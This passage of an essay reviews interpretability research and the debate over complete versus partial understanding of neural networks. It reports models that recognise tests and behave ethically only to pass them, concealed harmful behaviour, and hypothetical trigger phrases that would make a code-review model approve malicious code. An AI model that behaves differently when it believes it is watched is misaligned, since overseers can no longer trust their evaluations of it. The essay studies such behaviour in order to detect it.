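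Šekrst and Geld propose using this check routinely. If changing a claim doesn't affect the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim, and people should treat it as unverified. If the change does affect the reconstruction, they can test the claim on the target's behaviour. But even a successful test can have more than one explanation. Changing "reward" to "penalty" might have altered a belief about the reward, or it might have worked like an instruction to avoid even numbers.

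Dingeto instead suggests training the target model to keep chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read. In a model with 160 million weights, a separate probe would then rate a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. The probe remained accurate when Dingeto edited descriptions to include lies that still allowed good reconstruction. However, this method works only for facts that someone chose in advance.

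Descriptions of hidden motives are the hardest to check because nobody has a known answer to compare them with. But a claim about a motive can still predict behaviour, so Šekrst and Geld go a little too far when they conclude that the advice to confirm descriptions by other means fails exactly where people most need it. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, removing its representation of being tested should sometimes make it behave worse. When researchers used the Jacobian lens to suppress representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. To rule out general damage to the model, one would also have to suppress unrelated representations of similar strength and see whether its behaviour stayed the same.

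## How much understanding does each purpose require?

When Claude answered English prompts in Russian, researchers traced the fault to its training data with the help of a method that gets many details wrong. A partial and somewhat unreliable view of the model was enough for that purpose. Interpretability researchers disagree about how often such a view will be enough, so they also disagree about whether to try to explain a network completely or to learn only what helps with a particular task.

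### The case for a complete account

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) argues for trying to understand networks fully. Gao compares this to using a debugger, which shows a program's internal state as it runs. Programmers without one print out a few values at a time, and after many runs they may still have a misleading picture. Similarly, two hypotheses about a network may predict the same behaviour, for instance that it shares its developers' aims or that it only pretends to. Seeing the mechanism might show which is right when further tests of behaviour can't.

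Gao also expects future models to be very different from today's. If nobody knows why a safety method works, it may stop working without warning. Someone who does know has a better idea of which changes would break it.

Nobody has a precise definition of full understanding, but Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. For example, they can replace a feature's real activations with the ones its written explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs well. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to start with weaker ones. A 2022 explanation of how a model completes sentences like the one about Ann and Bob involved more than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each, and left out the MLPs. In sparse models, circuits for behaviours of similar complexity have about six channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that this comparison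 is awkward, because researchers trained the sparse models to be readable.

One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thinks full human understanding is unattainable, because AI systems absorb more detail from the world than a person could hold. Looking up the details as needed wouldn't solve this, because to be certain of one answer, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. Ambitious researchers could settle for answers that are much more reliable than other methods give, but the commenter doubts that this would differ from a pragmatic approach.

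Another commenter argues that partial methods can ultimately achieve less than a fuller account of the model. If developers use a signal from inside a model to decide which models to keep, they favour models that don't trigger it, including any that still have the problem. A fuller account might be harder to evade and would help developers correct the cause.

ARC tries to deduce a whole network's behaviour from its weights. It plans to have an algorithm read its explanations, so it avoids the objection about the limits of human understanding. Its programme is ambitious and mechanistic, but it may not count as interpretability, since no person would need to understand the result.

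### The case for partial insight

Neel Nanda, who worked out how a small transformer does modular addition, now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In July 2025, he told the interviewer Wiblin that models are too complex and messy for interpretability to guarantee that they aren't deceptive, but that partial understanding is still valuable. That December, his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering.

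The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still made significant errors, and when researchers removed one component of a model, others often compensated. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviours worth investigating directly, such as recognising when someone was testing them.

The team now starts with a goal that would help advanced AI go well, then picks a "proxy task" that shows whether the research is getting closer to it. It tries the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to get a steering vector, a direction they can add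 to or subtract from the activations as the model runs. When they subtracted the vector for recognising tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, though they did not know in any detail how the model recognised a test.

Google DeepMind notes that sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing the autoencoders' reconstruction errors, but couldn't tell from a given error how useful an autoencoder would be. It learned more by testing whether classifiers built from the autoencoders' features performed better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. The team still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

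Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that only catches explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Subtracting a steering vector might also change behaviour through a side effect, so the rise to 8% doesn't by itself show how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Google DeepMind thinks ambitious work can continue, but that people should judge it by how much it helps with tasks.

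Both sides accept that nobody can fully explain a large model today. They disagree more about whether partial methods will keep working as models become more capable, and whether researchers could produce a complete explanation in time for it to be useful.

### Amodei's deadline

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on having one within five to ten years, but thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive first, as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore called for more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China that might gain a year or two. Anthropic's own goal was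 that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

As of December 2026, Anthropic doesn't appear to have said publicly how close it is to this goal. Its published results suggest it is still far from it, since attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only a minority of prompts and most audits with natural language autoencoders failed. These results don't measure the share of a current model's problems that Anthropic can detect, because the methods and models have changed. But in November 2026, Barez and colleagues found that interpretability methods don't fully explain many behaviours, that they are hard to apply to the largest models, and that their value for safety is debated.

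It will also be hard to tell when Anthropic has reached the goal. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. If investigators found 15 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate would be 75%, but only for faults of that kind. Nobody knows how many natural faults a model has, so nobody can calculate what share an investigation found.

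### Understanding the world through a model

Scientists often use a neural network to learn about something else, such as a disease, and may not need to understand the network fully. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand a phenomenon.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that our understanding of a phenomenon is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, rather than by the model's opacity. A climate scientist, for example, doesn't need to know how a program calculates factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, as long as it gets them right. Similarly, a network might find visual patterns associated with cancer in photographs of skin. On Sullivan's view, doctors could learn from these patterns without knowing how the network works inside, provided medical evidence connected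 the patterns to the disease.

Critics reply that a factorial has a short, known definition, whereas nobody can write down the function that a trained image classifier computes. They also doubt that link uncertainty is separate from opacity. Suppose the skin classifier had learned to look for the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious moles. It would predict cancer well in photographs from the same clinics, but for a reason unrelated to the disease. To discover this, researchers would have to learn which features the classifier uses, so reducing the link uncertainty would require understanding the model better. The critics accept that an opaque model can make good predictions and suggest hypotheses, but they don't think this is enough to explain a phenomenon.

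In a study of type 2 diabetes that Oh discusses, researchers trained networks on images of pancreas tissue and used several methods to see which parts of the images mattered. The methods highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin. The researchers tested this suggestion by measuring distances in the tissue, and found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. This finding doesn't depend on whether they had explained the networks correctly, because it rests on measurements of the tissue.

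Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is deceptive is studying the network itself, so the explanation has to describe the network accurately.

### Trust without transparency

Another way to manage without transparency is to rely on a system's record. Durán and Formanek proposed this for computer simulations in 2018, calling it computational reliabilism. On this view, a reliable process can justify belief in its results even if nobody can follow its steps. In Durán's later version, as Oh describes it, the evidence for reliability comes from the algorithm's technical quality, its use of scientific theories and expert assessment, and its acceptance by scientific communities.

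A forecaster could trust a weather network if engineers had tested it thoroughly, meteorologists found its forecasts plausible and other forecasters had used it successfully. Acceptance by other forecasters is the weakest of these grounds, because a method can be widely used and still be unreliable. Oh cites a proof that some widely used methods of explaining networks can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

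Reliability also depends on the conditions. Good performance on ordinary days is weak evidence of reliability in a storm more severe than any on record. A process that is right 99.99% of the time is reliable by most standards, even if all its errors occur in the one situation where they would be disastrous.

### Can a false account give understanding?

Scientists often learn from models that they know are wrong. *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) compares simple, hand-built models of brain cells with neural networks that predict the activity of the same kinds of cells. The networks are far more accurate under natural conditions, but Chirimuuta argues that the simple models provide more understanding. For Chirimuuta, a model provides understanding if a scientist can tell roughly what it will do without an exact calculation.

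One simple model estimates the direction of an intended arm movement by adding up the activity of cells that each prefer a particular direction. It wrongly assumes that equal numbers of cells prefer each direction. Suppose one cell prefers north, one south and one west, but two prefer east, and each cell's activity varies with the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the movement. For a movement to the north-east, the model's estimate would be about 11 degrees too far east. Someone who knows the model could predict the direction of this error without calculating it. Scientists kept using the model after they found that its assumption was wrong.

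Chirimuuta concludes that an explanation doesn't have to be even approximately true to give understanding. A model that reproduced every detail of the brain would be as hard to understand as the brain. Writing out all of a neural network's equations wouldn't make it understandable either, because they would have too many terms to reason about.

The philosopher Kareem Khalifa has objected to this kind of view. One could also say that the arm-movement model helps because it is partly true, since the cells' activity does depend on direction. The false assumption simplifies the sum and does little harm as long as the numbers of cells are not too unequal.

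Oh addresses a related dilemma raised by the philosophers Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz. A completely accurate explanation of a complex network would be as opaque as the network, but a simpler one would be partly false. Oh proposes "bounded factivity", which means accepting a simplified explanation if its users say where it is inaccurate and test it within those limits.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, objects that such explanations only approximate what a network does. Oh replies that a simple, readable model is also an approximation, though of the world rather than of a network. But if a bank decides loans with a short formula, the formula may be wrong about who will repay, but it is exactly right about how the bank decides. A simplified explanation of a network can be wrong about both who will repay and how the network decides. Oh also concedes that the paper doesn't say how to measure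 the limits of an explanation or what limits would be good enough. Answering either question seems to require knowing what the explanation is for.

### Four purposes for one model

Suppose a software company uses a language model to approve or reject 10 million proposed changes to its code each year. The table shows what an account of the model would need to serve each of four purposes.

| Purpose | Inputs it must cover | What it must get right | What it may leave out |
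|---|---|---|---|
| Predict average accuracy | Typical changes | How often the model is right | The whole mechanism |
| Repair one fault | Changes that trigger the fault, and a broad sample of others | The effects of the repair | Anything that doesn't undo the repair or cause new faults |
| Explain one decision | One change and close variants of it | What caused this decision | Anything that made no difference to the decision |
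| Rule out a rare dangerous behaviour | Every change that anyone could submit | The worst case | Only what provably can't cause the behaviour |

To predict the model's average accuracy, the company can have experts check a random sample. If the model is right about 9,500 of 10,000 changes, its accuracy on similar changes is very likely between 94.5% and 95.5%. Nobody needs to know how the model works. The prediction may fail if the changes are no longer similar. For example, the model might be 98% accurate on Python code, which makes up 80% of the sample, and 83% accurate on C code, which makes up the rest. If the company began to use the two languages equally, the average would fall from 95% to 90.5%. The company could predict this from the sample only if it had recorded the language of each change.

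Repairing a fault requires some knowledge of causes. Suppose a model wrongly rejects safe code changes that have comments in Portuguese, and engineers find a steering vector that stops this. They can use it without knowing how the model reads Portuguese or reviews code, but they need to test the repair on new examples and check that the model hasn't started approving unsafe changes.

In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda describes a model that researchers had edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. An irrelevant mention of the tower could then cause an error. For example, when asked where Barack Obama was born, just after a sentence about loving the Eiffel Tower, the model answered Rome. Nanda says the edit added a very strong new association but left the old one in place. Such an edit might be enough to correct a harmless fact, but not to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons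 before publishing it, because other people could undo the suppression and recover the knowledge.

If the model rejects a developer's change, the developer may want to know why. The explanation only has to cover that change, but it has to identify the real cause. Suppose the explanation is that the developer left a password in the code. If the model approves the change once the password is removed, the explanation was probably right. But if the code also calls an unsafe function, and either problem alone is enough for a rejection, the model will still reject the change without the password, so the explanation should mention both problems. It can leave out how the model tells code from comments if that didn't affect the decision.

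Explaining many individual decisions doesn't necessarily explain the model. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would correctly show what mattered in that image, but not why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which let them predict that written labels would mislead the network in other images too.

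### Why ruling something out is hardest

Suppose the company wants to be sure that no secret phrase in a comment would make the model approve malicious code. If a million random tests produced no such approval, the company could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 3 in a million, which still allows up to 30 a year. That estimate assumes that future changes resemble the tests, but an attacker who knew the phrase could use it every time.

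Partial understanding can be enough to find a behaviour such as deception, because one confirmed example proves that it exists. Proving that it doesn't exist is much harder. Barez and colleagues imagine researchers who examine 30% of a model's computation and find no circuit for deception, though there could still be one in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers say which parts they examined and how, and claim only that they found no such circuit there. Wiblin points out that even if researchers understood a model much better, the deception could be in the last 10%, or the last 1%.

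Researchers need to know how much the unexplained part of a model could affect its output, not just how large that part is. Suppose the model approves a code change if a score is above 0, and the part that researchers understand always gives malicious code a score of −5 or less. If they can prove that the rest of the model never adds more than 3, it can't approve malicious code, even if they know nothing else about the rest. If the rest could add 8, they can't rule out that the model would approve malicious code. Tests on typical changes may not distinguish these two cases, because the rest might add almost nothing on most inputs and 8 in response to one phrase.

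Researchers would therefore need to prove a limit that holds for every input. Useful limits are hard to prove even for small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. A proof would also need a precise definition of malicious code. Deception would be at least as hard to define, because it can depend on what a model represents as true and what it is trying to achieve.

Barez and colleagues think ambitious interpretability best suits people whose main goal is to guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour. Nanda doubts that interpretability or any other method will provide such a guarantee, and recommends using several imperfect safeguards together. If three safeguards each missed a tenth of dangerous approvals, and their failures were independent, only 1 in 1,000 would get past all three. But if the same phrases fooled all three, 1 in 10 would still get through. A probe that reads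 the model's activations might catch cases that a check of the code would miss, so it could be a useful addition even if nobody fully understood the model. The company would still have to test whether the safeguards tend to fail on the same inputs.
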